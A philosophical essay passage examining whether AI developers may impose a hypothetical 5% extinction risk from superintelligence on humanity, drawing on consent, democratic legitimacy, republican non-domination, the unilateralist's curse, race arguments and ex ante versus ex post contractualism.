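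Even people who accept the distinction between doing and allowing harm may doubt that a ban on superintelligence merely allows it. A bystander who holds back a lifeguard while a swimmer drowns does something much worse than fail to help, and stopping a company from curing ageing could look very similar. But the bystander is right to hold the lifeguard back if the lifeguard is about to drive a speedboat through a crowd of other bathers. The five per cent case is more like the speedboat rescue, because nobody can rescue the people who want the gamble without endangering the people who don't.

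Another explanation is that the launch creates a new risk, while delay leaves an existing one in place. The difference matters, but there can't be an absolute rule against creating new risks without everyone's consent. Chlorinating drinking water adds small risks while removing much larger ones, and towns do it without asking every resident. Or suppose an asteroid had a 50% chance of destroying the Earth next month, and the only missile that could stop it had a 5% chance of destroying the Earth itself. It would be absurd to wait for all 8 billion people to consent before firing it.

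The asteroid resembles the emergencies in which doctors treat patients without consent, because there is no time to ask and little doubt about what nearly everyone would want. With ageing, by contrast, builders would have years to ask people about the gamble, and a great many would probably refuse. Asking would delay a launch that, if successful, might have saved many of the people who die in the meantime. But most people now alive would live through several years of asking, and nobody could undo a failed launch.

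The medical exception to consent applies when a person is a severe danger to third parties, and governments sometimes isolate people with a dangerous infection against their will. This exception does not support the builders. Someone who vetoes the gamble leaves other people to age and die, but she is not the source of that danger. She is more like a person who refuses to give a stranger a kidney. Surgeons may not take the kidney by force, even though the stranger may die and the refusal may be selfish.

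A refusal might carry less weight if the person refusing had caused the problem. Pacaol and Tumulak (2026) argue in *Earned Consent* that others may override people who withhold consent to solar geoengineering if those people are the main contributors to the emissions behind the climate crisis. This argument doesn't carry over to the five per cent case, because the people who refuse the gamble didn't cause ageing.

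## Who may decide for everyone

Eight billion people will never all agree about superintelligence, so any decision to build it will fall to a smaller group acting for the rest. Doctors rarely face this problem because they treat one patient at a time, but governments face it constantly when they build motorways, start wars and change drug laws over the objections of people who lost the vote. Perhaps whether to take the risk of building superintelligence should also go to a vote, but it is hard to say who should vote and what their vote could authorise.

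### A say for everyone affected

Many democratic theorists accept some version of the all-affected principle, which is that everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. The principle explains why villagers downstream should have a say about a new dam, even if the dam is in another country. Under a rival principle, only people who must obey a decision get a say in it. This rival principle works well for tax law but badly for risk. If the United States let a company launch a superintelligence, a farmer in Kenya would get no say because she wouldn't have to obey any new law, even though the launch could kill her.

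The usual objection to the all-affected principle is that it includes too many people. The philosopher Robert Goodin argued in 2007 that, taken seriously, it would give nearly everyone in the world a vote on nearly everything, since almost any decision might affect almost anyone. It can also be hard to tell in advance who should have a vote, because the villagers are in danger only if the dam goes ahead. Neither problem matters much in the five per cent case, because the decision affects everybody whichever way it goes, and about as seriously as any decision could.

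The principle therefore requires an electorate of all humanity, which doesn't exist. India's general election of 2024, the largest in history, drew about 640 million voters, or 8% of the people in the world. Even a law that every American supported would have the backing of only about 4% of the people at risk. The United Nations includes nearly every country, but its General Assembly gives one vote each to Tuvalu, with about 10,000 people, and India, with 1.4 billion. Many of its members also have governments that their people didn't freely elect.

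Some alternatives to a world election would be easier to arrange. In 2021 organisers chose about 100 people by lottery from around the world to discuss climate change. A similar assembly could study superintelligence for months and would resemble humanity more closely than any parliament does, but without real power it would only be a discussion group. National governments could also negotiate an agreement on behalf of their citizens. Both are poor substitutes for a vote of all humanity, but they are better than leaving the decision to whoever owns the computers, because the lack of a world electorate doesn't give the builders any authority.

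### Whether a majority may stake a minority's lives

Suppose the world voted on the five per cent case, and 60% of adults chose the gamble. The main argument for accepting the result is that a majority vote treats people as equals. If the 40% could block the project, their votes would in effect count for more. The majority also wouldn't be persecuting anyone, since both groups would face the same danger and share the same benefits.

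Democracies have imposed comparable risks before. About 16 million Americans served in the Second World War, most of them drafted, and about 400,000 (2.5%) died. Anyone who thinks the draft was justified must accept that a majority may sometimes expose unwilling people to a few per cent chance of death.

But unlike the gamble, the war was meant to defeat aggressors who were already killing people. The government drafted adults, not infants, and allowed conscientious objectors to refuse combat. A vote on superintelligence would also leave out the world's children. If about 5.6 billion of the 8 billion people at risk are adults, 60% of adults would be 3.4 billion people, or only 42% of everyone at risk.

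Losing an election is also easier to accept when there will be another one. A minority that loses a vote on taxes can try to become the majority before the next election. A minority that voted against the gamble would never get that chance if the gamble failed. A vote against the gamble is easier to reverse, because the losing side can campaign for another vote, although some of its members will have died of old age by then.

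A majority vote would make the gamble far more legitimate than a decision by a few builders, but it would not settle everything. Most constitutions stop majorities from doing certain things to individuals, above all killing them. A risk of death is less serious than certain death, and societies must be able to take some risks without everyone's agreement. A greater risk can reasonably require a larger majority, but no majority is obviously large enough to justify a 5% chance of extinction.

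### Living at someone else's mercy

Suppose instead that the builders go ahead without asking anyone, and the gamble succeeds, giving everybody a far longer life. Republican political theory, which takes its name from ancient Rome, explains why people might still have a complaint. Republicans such as the philosopher Philip Pettit hold that people are free only if nobody has unchecked power over them. Pettit calls being subject to such power domination. The standard example is a slave whose kind master never beats him and lets him do as he likes. The slave still isn't free, because the master could change his mind tomorrow and nobody would stop him.

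Douglas and colleagues apply the idea to AI. They point out that people who are exposed to an AI system but have no say over it depend on those who do, which puts them at risk of domination. In their view, the ethical responsibilities of the people in charge keep this dependence from becoming domination. A stricter republican would reply that a conscientious developer is still like the kind master, and that the people at risk are free only if they have some way to hold the developer to those responsibilities.

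By this standard, people who could harm others don't dominate them if that power is checked. Any driver could run over a pedestrian, but a court can jail drivers for reckless driving, and they know it. No court could punish anyone after human extinction, so a check on the builders would have to come beforehand, from somebody who could stop them.

The existing checks are weak. In September 2026, President Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on superintelligence that covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that it is voluntary. Basu (2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

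Anthropic promised that month to give outside evaluators much the same access as its own employees. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared them to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, answers that bank supervisors have power only because the government requires banks to admit them and can fine banks that misbehave. A company that invites evaluators in can also ask them to leave. Karpf's objection is sound for voluntary evaluators, but Amodei has also called on governments to make such access compulsory for the leading companies. Such a law, with real penalties, would answer much of the objection.

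In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says he thinks the danger of AI depends on how developers build it and how societies govern it, and that the right choices can make the danger very small. He rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling "grim cosmic dice" with fixed odds. This is a fair criticism of the five per cent case, which stipulates a fixed risk, but it strengthens the republican objection. If the danger depends on how careful the builders are, everyone else's life depends on their staying careful. Amodei says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI couldn't be built safely, and he may well mean it, but the decision would still be Anthropic's.

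### The unilateralist's curse

Unchecked power can be dangerous even when everyone who has it means well. In a 2016 paper, Bostrom, Sandberg and the philosopher Thomas Douglas imagine twenty countries that could each cool the planet by spraying sulphate particles into the air. Nineteen decide that spraying would do more harm than good, but the twentieth disagrees and sprays, which affects the whole world. When any one member of a group can act for everybody, the most optimistic member decides, and that member is the most likely to have overestimated the benefits. The three philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse.

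A small example shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose ten groups could each start a project that is in fact too dangerous. They judge it independently, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly deciding that it is safe. Each group then has a 90% chance of getting it right, and the chance that all ten do is

0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35

So there is a 65% chance that at least one group goes ahead, even though each group is quite reliable. If the project needed approval from two groups, the chance would fall to 26%. If it needed approval from six of the ten, the chance would be about 1 in 7,000.

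Real companies don't judge independently, because they hire from the same universities and read the same research. If all ten groups always made the same mistakes, the chance that somebody went ahead would stay at 10%, but requiring a majority would not lower it. The approval of six AI companies would therefore be less reassuring than if they had judged independently, especially since people who think superintelligence is too dangerous tend not to start companies to build it.

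As a remedy, Bostrom and his co-authors propose a "principle of conformity", under which people would give some weight to what others in the same position would do instead of acting on their own judgement alone. Suppose a project is initially as likely to be safe as dangerous, and every group that assesses it is right 90% of the time. One group thinks it is safe, but two others, working independently, think it is dangerous. The odds are then nine to one that the project is dangerous, and the optimistic group should believe this too, even if it can't find a mistake in its own reasoning.

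The same arithmetic counts against giving every group a veto. If a project is safe, and each of ten groups has a 10% chance of wrongly thinking it dangerous, a rule requiring all ten to agree will block it 65% of the time. The curse is therefore a reason to pool judgements, not to always side with the most cautious group. When the risk is extinction, however, wrongly going ahead is worse than wrongly blocking a project, because groups that block it can change their minds later.

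### What people have asked for

In October 2025 the Statement on Superintelligence, signed by tens of thousands of people, called for a ban on developing superintelligence until most scientists agree that developers will do it safely and keep it under control, and until the plan has "strong public buy-in" (quoted in Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*). It makes sense to have both conditions, because scientists can estimate how likely a disaster is but have no special authority to decide whether the risk is worth taking. The statement doesn't specify how strong the public's support must be or which public has to give it.

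Torres (2026), in *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence*, accuses AI companies of deploying extremely dangerous technologies unilaterally, without the people's consent, while "making noises about respecting democracy". In republican political theory, a tyrant is someone with unchecked power over others, however pleasant they are to deal with. The charge of tyranny is much easier to defend in that sense than in the everyday one, which may sound too strong for companies whose products people use freely. The republican charge fits a launch that could kill everyone better than an ordinary chatbot.

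Americans, at least, want more caution. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports an AP-NORC poll in which 64% of adults said AI is developing too fast, 27% said the pace is about right and 8% said it is too slow. About eight in ten thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, compared with about half for promoting innovation and slightly fewer for competing with China. In a September 2026 Quinnipiac poll, included in Our World in Data's November 2026 comparison of surveys, 73% were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

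These polls make it hard for an American company to claim public support, and politicians can learn from them what voters care about. But they can't authorise or forbid anything. The respondents were all Americans, hadn't heard a debate and knew that their answers wouldn't bind anyone. Someone who says that AI is moving too fast might want a ban, a slower pace or just better rules for schools. A poll in which 64% welcomed the gamble would have the same defects, so builders couldn't treat it as permission either.

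Governments have begun to discuss the question. On 30 November 2026 the UK prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, according to the Prime Minister's Office. Americans told AP-NORC they want something similar. But "humans" could mean everyone or a handful of executives. A superintelligence controlled by one company would meet Burnham's condition, even though nobody outside the company would have any control over it.

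Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, propose a much more detailed agreement. It would ban training AI models with more than 10²⁴ operations and monitor training runs that use between 10²² and 10²⁴. Nobody could keep more than 16 advanced AI chips, or their equivalent, outside monitored facilities. Sixteen of these chips cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the limit would affect companies and universities but hardly any private individuals. The ban might last for decades, until developers could build superintelligence safely. Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for the agreement doesn't yet exist.

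At first, a council of the United States and China would run the agreement. Those two countries contain a little over a fifth of the world's people, and one of them isn't a democracy. A republican should also be uneasy, since the other 6 billion people would have little control over a body with great power over what they may research and build. Scher and colleagues reply that a small council can act faster, that it reflects where power already lies, and that more countries could join later. They accept that the agreement brings some risk of authoritarianism, but think the present course brings more. Their case is reasonable for an emergency measure. The council's power to stop people from building something is serious, but it is smaller than the power to gamble with their lives. Letting the same two governments decide when to launch would be much harder to justify.

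### Whether others would build it anyway

Few developers claim that humanity has authorised them to build superintelligence. Their main defence is that somebody else would build it if they didn't. Scher and colleagues report that Elon Musk has indicated he joined the race because he believed superintelligence would happen without him. Amodei writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that not building AI either deprives humanity of its benefits or "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers".

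The defence usually runs together three claims:

1. My stopping changes nothing.
2. My taking part lowers the risk.
3. So I do no wrong by taking part.

One company probably couldn't prevent superintelligence by stopping, because its competitors appear to be close behind. Amodei, quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), says that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the whole United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might take about six months to catch up.

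But even a few months matter. Amodei thinks an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the danger, and he calls Anthropic's six-week delay in training its next model "very substantial". If six weeks matter that much, stopping altogether would matter too. He also admits that a leading company speeds up the whole field, so a leader that stopped would slow it down.

The claim that the race would go on without any one company also has a problem when every company makes it. The philosopher Jonathan Glover imagined a hundred bandits who raid a village where a hundred people each have a bowl of a hundred beans. Each bandit takes one bean from every bowl, which makes no noticeable difference to any villager's lunch, but together they take all the beans. Likewise, each company might be right about its own effect, even though the race consists entirely of companies making this claim.

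Countries can make the same mistake. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argue that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, and that the United States should avoid provoking it. If they are right, Americans who race because they expect China to get there first otherwise may help provoke China into racing. However, China's intentions are hard to know from outside and could change.

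The claim that taking part lowers the risk is more interesting because it doesn't depend on the participant being powerless. Amodei calls Anthropic's strategy a "Race to the Top", in which its good safety practices attract talented people and rivals copy those practices to compete for them. He says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice won them over, and that those companies nearly always become more interested in it. He believes this can make the overall danger lower than it would be without Anthropic.

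Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that a company racing to superintelligence in order to lead on safety makes others race to superintelligence too. An invented example shows how much depends on this. Suppose that without a careful company, somebody would launch a superintelligence with a 10% chance of killing everyone. A careful company then joins the race. It has an even chance of launching first, and its own launch would carry a risk of only 5%. If its rivals copy some of its methods and their risk falls to 8%, the total risk is

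0.5 × 5% + 0.5 × 8% = 6.5%

But if the other companies hurry to beat the careful one and their risk rises above 15%, the total risk rises above 10%. The careful company has then made things worse just by taking part, even if it is by far the safest in the race.

Nobody knows the real numbers, and the companies are badly placed to guess them. Anthropic's initial public offering in November 2026 raised more than $81 billion and valued the company at $1.5 trillion, according to the Center for AI Safety newsletter *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). People with that much at stake can easily persuade themselves that the world needs them to win. The unilateralist's curse also applies, since any company can enter the race once it decides that it would be safer than the others. OpenAI's founders worried about what Google would do with advanced AI, and Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly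 over safety. Their concerns may have been sincere, but each new company added another competitor to the race.

The Center for AI Safety and its allies published *The MisAnthropic Statement* (2026) the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. The signatories accuse Anthropic of racing to be the first to build self-improving AI while warning that such AI could escape human control. They say the company has weakened its safety pledges and uses its reputation for safety to attract investors, and they urge people to reject its "reckless attempt to amass power in the name of the greater good." They include moral philosophers, AI safety researchers and people who want AI built as fast as possible. In *‘Not a safe AI company’*, Constantin (2026) reports that the center's director, Dan Hendrycks, warned about companies that come to believe everyone will be better off if they dominate.

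The center charges that in February Anthropic dropped its commitments to pause on its own if necessary. This counts against Amodei's account, because a race to the top can work only if the leader keeps to standards that put it at a disadvantage. But Amodei says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission, and the six-week delay is an example. The evidence is mixed, and the center's statement doesn't show that Anthropic has made the world more dangerous overall. Still, a company that exposes 8 billion people to a risk should have to show that taking part makes them safer, rather than leaving them to prove that it doesn't.

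Even if both factual claims were true, it wouldn't follow that the builders do no wrong. A hired killer can't excuse himself by pointing out that someone else would have taken the job. His case is easy because he does nothing for the victim. The philosopher Bernard Williams imagined a harder case, in which George, a chemist who opposes chemical and biological weapons, is offered a job developing them. If he refuses, the job will go to someone who would do the work much more enthusiastically, so taking it would probably lead to fewer weapons. Many consequentialists would tell George to take it. Williams thought this ignores something important, because George is responsible for his own actions in a way that he isn't responsible for the other chemist's.

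People at risk may care less about George's integrity than about their own safety. Suppose two drunk friends are about to drive home through a crowded town, and the less drunk one takes the wheel. If the car would have left anyway, pedestrians are safer with him driving, and it would be strange for them to wish he had refused to drive. But he has a good excuse only if he couldn't have hidden the keys or called the police. He also has to drive as slowly as he can and pull over if the police turn up.

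By that standard, a developer who joins the race because it can't be stopped should be doing everything possible to get it stopped. Amodei does some of this. He has asked for legislation, for limits on how fast AI may improve itself and for coordination with China. But he also says that stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable". If it were only infeasible, he could use the less drunk driver's defence. But if he also thinks it is undesirable, he would want development to continue even if everyone could agree to stop, because he thinks the benefits are worth the risk. He may be right about that, but then he can no longer justify the risk by pointing to other developers, and he needs some authority to make the choice for everyone else.

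## Whether each person could reasonably reject the gamble

Builders who have no authority to choose for everyone might still justify the gamble to each person they endanger. Contractualism judges acts by this kind of justification, holding that an act is wrong if somebody affected could reasonably reject any principle that would permit it. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon's *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) is the best-known statement of the view.

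Scanlon (2025), in *Contractualism and Intuitionism*, says he somewhat regrets the name "contractualism", because the view depends on how good people's reasons are and not on any actual or hypothetical agreement between them. Contractualism therefore doesn't give all 8 billion people a veto over the gamble, since only good objections count. Someone who objects because they dislike the builders' logo, for example, hasn't reasonably rejected it. Deciding which objections are good is difficult, and Scanlon allows that some questions about the strength of people's reasons may have no definite answer.

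### Comparing complaints one at a time

In an example of Scanlon's, a technician called Jones is caught on live wires during the World Cup final and is in agony. Rescuers can free him only by cutting off the broadcast for ten minutes, which would annoy many millions of viewers. With enough viewers, their total annoyance would presumably outweigh his pain, but most people think the rescuers should free him anyway. Rethink Priorities' *If Contractualism, Then AMF* uses the example to explain contractualism, which reaches the same answer because it lets people object to a principle only on their own behalf. The rescuers therefore compare Jones's complaint with each individual viewer's, and his is always stronger.

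Contractualists refuse to add up the viewers' annoyance because nobody suffers the total. *On Ex Ante Contractualism* (Rüger 2018) quotes C. S. Lewis's point that when two people in a room both have toothache, nobody there has a pain twice as bad.

This rule is awkward for critics of superintelligence, who often stress that it endangers 8 billion people. If complaints can't be added together, 8 billion complaints about a 5% chance of death are no stronger than one, so the objection must succeed when a single person makes it. Some contractualists soften the rule and let numbers matter between complaints of similar size. They would spare a million people a slightly milder shock rather than spare Jones his, but they would not let any number of missed goals outweigh his pain.

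### Before and after the outcome

Jones is already in pain, so his complaint is clear. Most harms begin as risks, and contractualists disagree about how to treat risks. In an example from *Contractualism and social risk* (Frick, 2015), a virus will kill a million children unless they get a vaccine. One vaccine would save every child but permanently paralyse one of each child's legs. A riskier vaccine would give each child, independently, a 99.9% chance of escaping unharmed and a 0.1% chance of dying, so about 1,000 children would die.

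Under ex ante contractualism, we judge a choice by each person's prospects before anyone knows the outcome. Rüger illustrates this with a girl called Ann. If a healthy life is worth 10 to her, life with a paralysed leg 8 and death 0, then the riskier vaccine is worth 9.99 on average and the disabling one 8. Anyone who cared only about Ann would pick the riskier vaccine, and the same is true for every other child. Doctors who picked it could truthfully tell each family that, as far as anybody could know, they had done what was best for that child.

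The ex post version is based on how people actually fare in each possible outcome. The riskier vaccine will almost certainly fail to save some child, and losing one's life is grounds for a much stronger complaint than losing the use of a leg. The ex post version therefore supports the disabling vaccine, which leaves a million children unable to use one leg. Most parents would surely find that a strange way to protect their children. Scanlon originally held the ex post view but has since changed his mind, and according to Rüger he credits an early version of Frick's article.

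In Frick's version, more matters than the number of deaths. He also imagines a vaccine that would save 999,000 children completely but do nothing for 1,000 others, whom doctors can already identify by their genes. The expected death toll is the same as for the riskier vaccine, but these 1,000 children have no chance of being saved, so Frick would give everyone the disabling vaccine instead. By that standard, the five per cent case is more like the riskier vaccine, because we know of no one whom the project is certain to kill.

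Fried (2015) argues in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?* that the ex post version of contractualism proves too much and the ex ante version too little.

The ex post version is too strict because it would forbid much of ordinary life. Ashford (2003), in *The demandingness of Scanlon's contractualism*, gives the example of air travel. Parts occasionally fall off aeroplanes and badly injure people on the ground, some of whom never fly. With enough flights, this is bound to happen to someone, and that person's complaint is stronger than any traveller's complaint about having to stay at home. The ex post version would therefore seem to ban flying. Fried borrows the phrase "moral gridlock" for the result, because somebody could veto nearly anything.

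The ex ante version avoids gridlock, but Fried thinks it does so by adding up benefits under another name. When risks fall evenly, the principle that gives each person the best prospects will usually produce the greatest total benefit. Contractualists would then approve the trade-offs they set out to oppose.

In an example of Rüger's, a villain holds 26 hostages in glass boxes, one of ordinary glass and 25 of thick glass. He will either shoot at the ordinary box, killing the person inside, or shoot at the other 25, leaving those hostages slightly disfigured. If everyone can see that a hostage called Zeta is in the ordinary box, contractualists will save her. Now suppose the boxes are opaque and nobody knows who is in which. If a disfigured life is worth 9.5 out of 10, each hostage's prospects are worth 9.62 if the villain shoots at the ordinary box and 9.52 if he shoots at the others. The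 ex ante version therefore permits him to kill the person in the ordinary box, although not knowing who that is hardly seems a good enough reason to let somebody die.

Fried discusses a similar puzzle from the philosopher Frances Kamm. A town may let its ambulances speed if this saves five patients for every pedestrian it kills. But Kamm thinks the town must not stop drivers from braking for a pedestrian in the road, even if five patients inside would die as a result. A rule against braking might have given everyone better prospects beforehand, but once the pedestrian is in the road, it is clear who will die under it. In the five per cent case, nobody can be identified as a victim before everyone dies.

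### The dying patient and the healthy child

On the ex ante version, the gamble may be much easier to justify to some people than to others. A healthy eight-year-old who can expect another 75 years would be risking an entire normal life. A 30-year-old with a month to live would be risking only that month for a 95% chance of centuries, so it is hard to see what complaint he could have.

Even so, the child loses less than four years on average from the gamble (5% of 75), and on Bostrom's figures she stands to gain far more. She has a strong complaint only if a normal life matters much more to her than the centuries after it, which seems a sensible view. Many people would think a child who dies at eight is far worse off than someone who dies at 83 and misses another 1,300 years, although the second person loses many more years. A contractualist who measures complaints in years alone will disagree.

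The child has a better complaint if the builders could wait. Suppose a year's delay would cut the risk from 5% to 3%. She is nearly certain to live through the year, so her chance of a far longer life would rise from 95% to about 97%. The patient's chance would fall from 95% to almost nothing. If we compare their complaints, his against waiting is much stronger than hers against going ahead.

Strict ex ante contractualism would therefore require the builders to launch at once, even if only one person in the world were dying and waiting would be better for 2 billion children. Somebody else would be dying next year, so the same argument would then count against any further delay. Counting expected deaths, a one-year delay is better, because it would prevent 160 million expected deaths from the project, while about 62 million people would die during the year.

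Frick considers a small version of this problem. A miner is trapped underground, and the money for his rescue could instead cut the risk of a fatal accident for 100 other miners from 3% to 1%, saving two lives on average. Frick would rescue the trapped miner because his complaint is the strongest. But with 1,000 other miners, and twenty lives at stake on average, Frick admits that the theory goes too far. He would let other moral principles, such as concern about the total loss of life, override it when enough people would die. This seems right to me, but it means that the strongest complaint no longer settles the matter, and in the five per cent case the number of lives at stake could hardly be larger.

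Contractualists who let numbers matter between similar complaints can avoid the problem if the child's complaint is serious enough to count against the patient's. In *Longtermism and aggregation*, Curran (2025) suggests a test for this, based on work by the philosopher Alex Voorhoeve. A smaller complaint counts against a larger one only if a person could permissibly refuse to bear the smaller burden to save someone else from the larger one. In Curran's example, Harry sees a child choking on the other side of a fairly dangerous road. He has to cross to help, despite a tiny chance that a car will kill him, so tiny risks of death don't count against near-certain death.

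Launching now instead of next year adds two percentage points of risk, which isn't tiny. If Harry had a one-in-fifty chance of dying on the way, crossing would be brave, but I doubt it would be his duty. If it wouldn't be, the child's complaint passes the test. Billions of people share that complaint, and together they could outweigh the dying.

The builders also have to justify a principle, not just a single act. Scanlon looks at principles partly because small burdens add up when many people act on the same principle, and partly because people want some assurance about what others will do to them. A principle that allows one group to take a 5% risk with everyone's life also allows other groups to do it, and humanity would be unlikely to survive many such projects. The child could reasonably reject that principle. The builders might propose a narrower one that allows only one launch, but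 they would have to explain why that launch should be theirs.

Her complaint can also be about her authority over her own life, not only the years she might lose. In a passage that Fried quotes, Scanlon says that nobody could reasonably deny that people have a special authority over their own lives and bodies. The builders override that authority if they launch, whereas if they wait, the patient dies of a disease they didn't cause. A contractualist can therefore give the child's complaint extra weight, though the patient may reply that this distinction doesn't help him.

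### When there are only losers

The ex post version would seem to condemn the gamble outright if it gave every possible death its full weight, because failure would give all 8 billion people a complaint of death, which is about as strong as a complaint can be. But defenders of this version don't usually give every possible death that weight. Endörfer (2025), in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, counts a harm in full only if it is foreseeable, meaning that somebody is nearly certain to suffer it. Without such a limit, nobody would be allowed to cure a migraine with a method that had a one-in-a-billion chance of killing a bystander.

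In the five per cent case, this limit strangely makes the gamble easier to justify if everyone lives or dies together than if the risks are independent. With independent risks, a great many deaths would be practically certain, and the complaints about them would count in full. If everyone lives or dies together, there is a 95% chance that nobody dies, so no death is foreseeable in Endörfer's sense and each complaint counts for only a twentieth of its full strength.

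Curran accepts this kind of reasoning in an example about charity. A philanthropist can pay to cure ten dying patients, or fund AI safety research that would halve a country's one-in-a-million risk of a catastrophe that would kill all 100 million inhabitants. The research would save 50 lives on average, but in every possible outcome either the whole country dies or nobody does, and the second is overwhelmingly likely. Curran concludes that the inhabitants' complaints are too weak to compete with the patients', on either version of contractualism. Rethink Priorities similarly argues that contractualists should usually help the world's poorest people before trying to slightly reduce the risk of extinction.

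That conclusion does little to help the builders' case. The research in Curran's example lowers each person's risk by five in ten million, whereas cancelling the project in the 5% case lowers it by five in a hundred, 100,000 times as much. It is also odd that a person's complaint about a 5% chance of death should depend on whether the neighbours would die too. In reply to a similar worry, Curran says that averages don't matter in themselves, and that people have to justify their acts by what they can reasonably expect to happen. But someone who fires a revolver with twenty chambers and one bullet at another person can reasonably expect the victim to survive, and the victim can still object.

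A failed gamble would also differ from the vaccine case because nobody would benefit. A child who dies from the riskier vaccine could complain that 999,000 others stayed healthy because doctors took a chance that killed her. Nobody could make that complaint if the gamble failed. This makes the gamble harder to reject, since contractualists worry above all about sacrificing one person for others.

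It also means the builders can't justify the gamble in the usual way, by pointing to people who gained. They could only tell each victim that the odds had been good. This is the ex ante justification, so both versions depend on whether the risk was a reasonable one to take with that person's life.

There are intermediate versions too. Suikkanen's *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism* counts both the harms people suffer and the risks they live under. People would then have some complaint about years spent in danger even if the gamble succeeded. *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* proposes discounting complaints by the objective risk instead of the risk given what anyone knows. This could make a large difference for a real superintelligence. If its design already determines how it will behave, the objective chance that it kills everyone might be close to 0% or close to 100% by launch, and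 the builders wouldn't know which.

### How much caution is reasonable

Whether a risk is reasonable depends partly on how cautious a person is. Most decision theorists say that rational people value a gamble at the average value of its outcomes, weighted by probability. Buchak (2017), in *Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance*, thinks a rational person may instead give extra weight to the worse outcomes, and her theory of risk-weighted expected utility describes how.

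Buchak imagines somebody with a dull, secure job, worth 4 on some scale of wellbeing, who could join a risky start-up. The start-up will leave them with at least 1. There is an 80% chance of at least 3 more, a 30% chance of a further 2, and a 1% chance of a further 1. Weighted by probability, it is worth

1 + 0.8 × 3 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.01 × 1 = 4.01

which is slightly better than the job. But a cautious person cares less about a benefit when there is some chance of missing it. Buchak represents this with a risk function, r(p), which gives the weight of a benefit that has probability p. One example is r(p) = p², so an 80% chance gets a weight of 0.64 and a 30% chance only 0.09. The start-up is then worth

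1 + 0.64 × 3 + 0.09 × 2 + 0.0001 × 1 ≈ 3.10

and the cautious person keeps the job. On Buchak's theory neither choice is irrational, because two people can agree about the odds and about how good each outcome would be, and still differ about how much to risk.

The same function lowers the risk of extinction that a person should accept. In Bostrom's simple model, people have 40 years left without superintelligence and 1,400 if it succeeds. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, a person with this risk function should accept the gamble if

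(1 − x)² × 1,400 > 40

Dividing by 1,400 and taking the square root gives 1 − x greater than about 0.17, so the limit falls from 97% to about 83%. The table also shows the limits if people discount future years by 3%, and if success adds only 20 years. The cautious limits come from putting Bostrom's lifespans into Buchak's formula, and are not figures that either of them gives.

| Assumptions | Limit for an ordinary average | Limit if r(p) = p² | Weight at which a 5% risk becomes too much |
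|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400 years after success | 97% | 83% | 19 times its size |
| 1,400 years, 3% discount | 44% | 25% | 9 times its size |
| 60 years, 3% discount | 15% | 8% | 3 times its size |

Someone with this risk function would still accept the 5% case in every row, because squaring the 95% chance of survival gives about 90%, so the danger gets only about twice its ordinary weight. The last column shows how much weight a person would have to give a 5% chance of death before refusing. With 1,400 years and a 3% discount, it is about nine times the ordinary weight. Such a person would be very cautious but could still live normally. They would treat a one in ten million chance of killing a pedestrian while driving past as nine in ten million, which is still tiny.

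### Choosing for other people

The builders may be bolder than most people, so it matters whose attitude to risk they should use. *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another* (2022) distinguishes three possible rules for people who choose for others: they may use any rational attitude, they must use one particular attitude, or they must use the attitude of the people they choose for.

Buchak combines the last two. She imagines an acquaintance whose sore shoulder is equally likely to be caused by a muscle spasm or a pulled muscle. Heat would cure a spasm but make a pulled muscle intensely painful. Ice would do nothing for a spasm and slightly relieve a pulled muscle. Someone could reasonably try heat on their own shoulder, but Buchak thinks they should give the acquaintance ice, unless they know that he would rather take the chance.

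Her rule is to follow the other person's attitude to risk if we know it, and otherwise to assume the most cautious attitude that is still reasonable. She doesn't apply this rule to tastes. If most people prefer chocolate ice cream, that is a reason to buy an acquaintance chocolate. But we don't have a good enough reason to try the heat on him just because most people would try it, when a sizeable minority wouldn't. This is another reason a favourable poll wouldn't permit the builders to take the gamble for everyone.

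The rule fits contractualism well, because Buchak thinks a choice for someone else is justified if no reasonable person would reject it as too risky. On this view, the builders must ask what the most cautious reasonable person would accept, not what they would accept themselves. In the five per cent case, this could well be a reason to refuse the gamble.

Defenders of the gamble can reply that nobody knows where reasonable caution ends. Buchak admits there may be no precise line. She thinks it is unreasonable never to leave home for fear of a car accident, but few cases are that clear, so each side can choose a limit that gives the answer it already wanted. The rule forbids the gamble in the middle row of the table if it is reasonable to give a 5% chance of death nine times its ordinary weight, but allows it if three times is the most that is reasonable.

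Extreme caution would also count against leaving things as they are. Someone who looked only at the worst possible outcome would have no reason to prefer launching a superintelligence or not launching one, because they might die tomorrow in either case. They would also have to reject ordinary life in favour of anything with a slightly better worst case.

Even moderate caution makes ordinary life look worse, because ordinary life is risky too. The 25% limit in the table assumes that people are certain to live their remaining 40 years, but some will die much sooner. If we also apply r(p) = p² to these everyday risks, the limit rises to about 37%. Without the discount, it stays at 83%. Caution therefore gives people some reason to want a cure for ageing, as well as a reason to fear the gamble.

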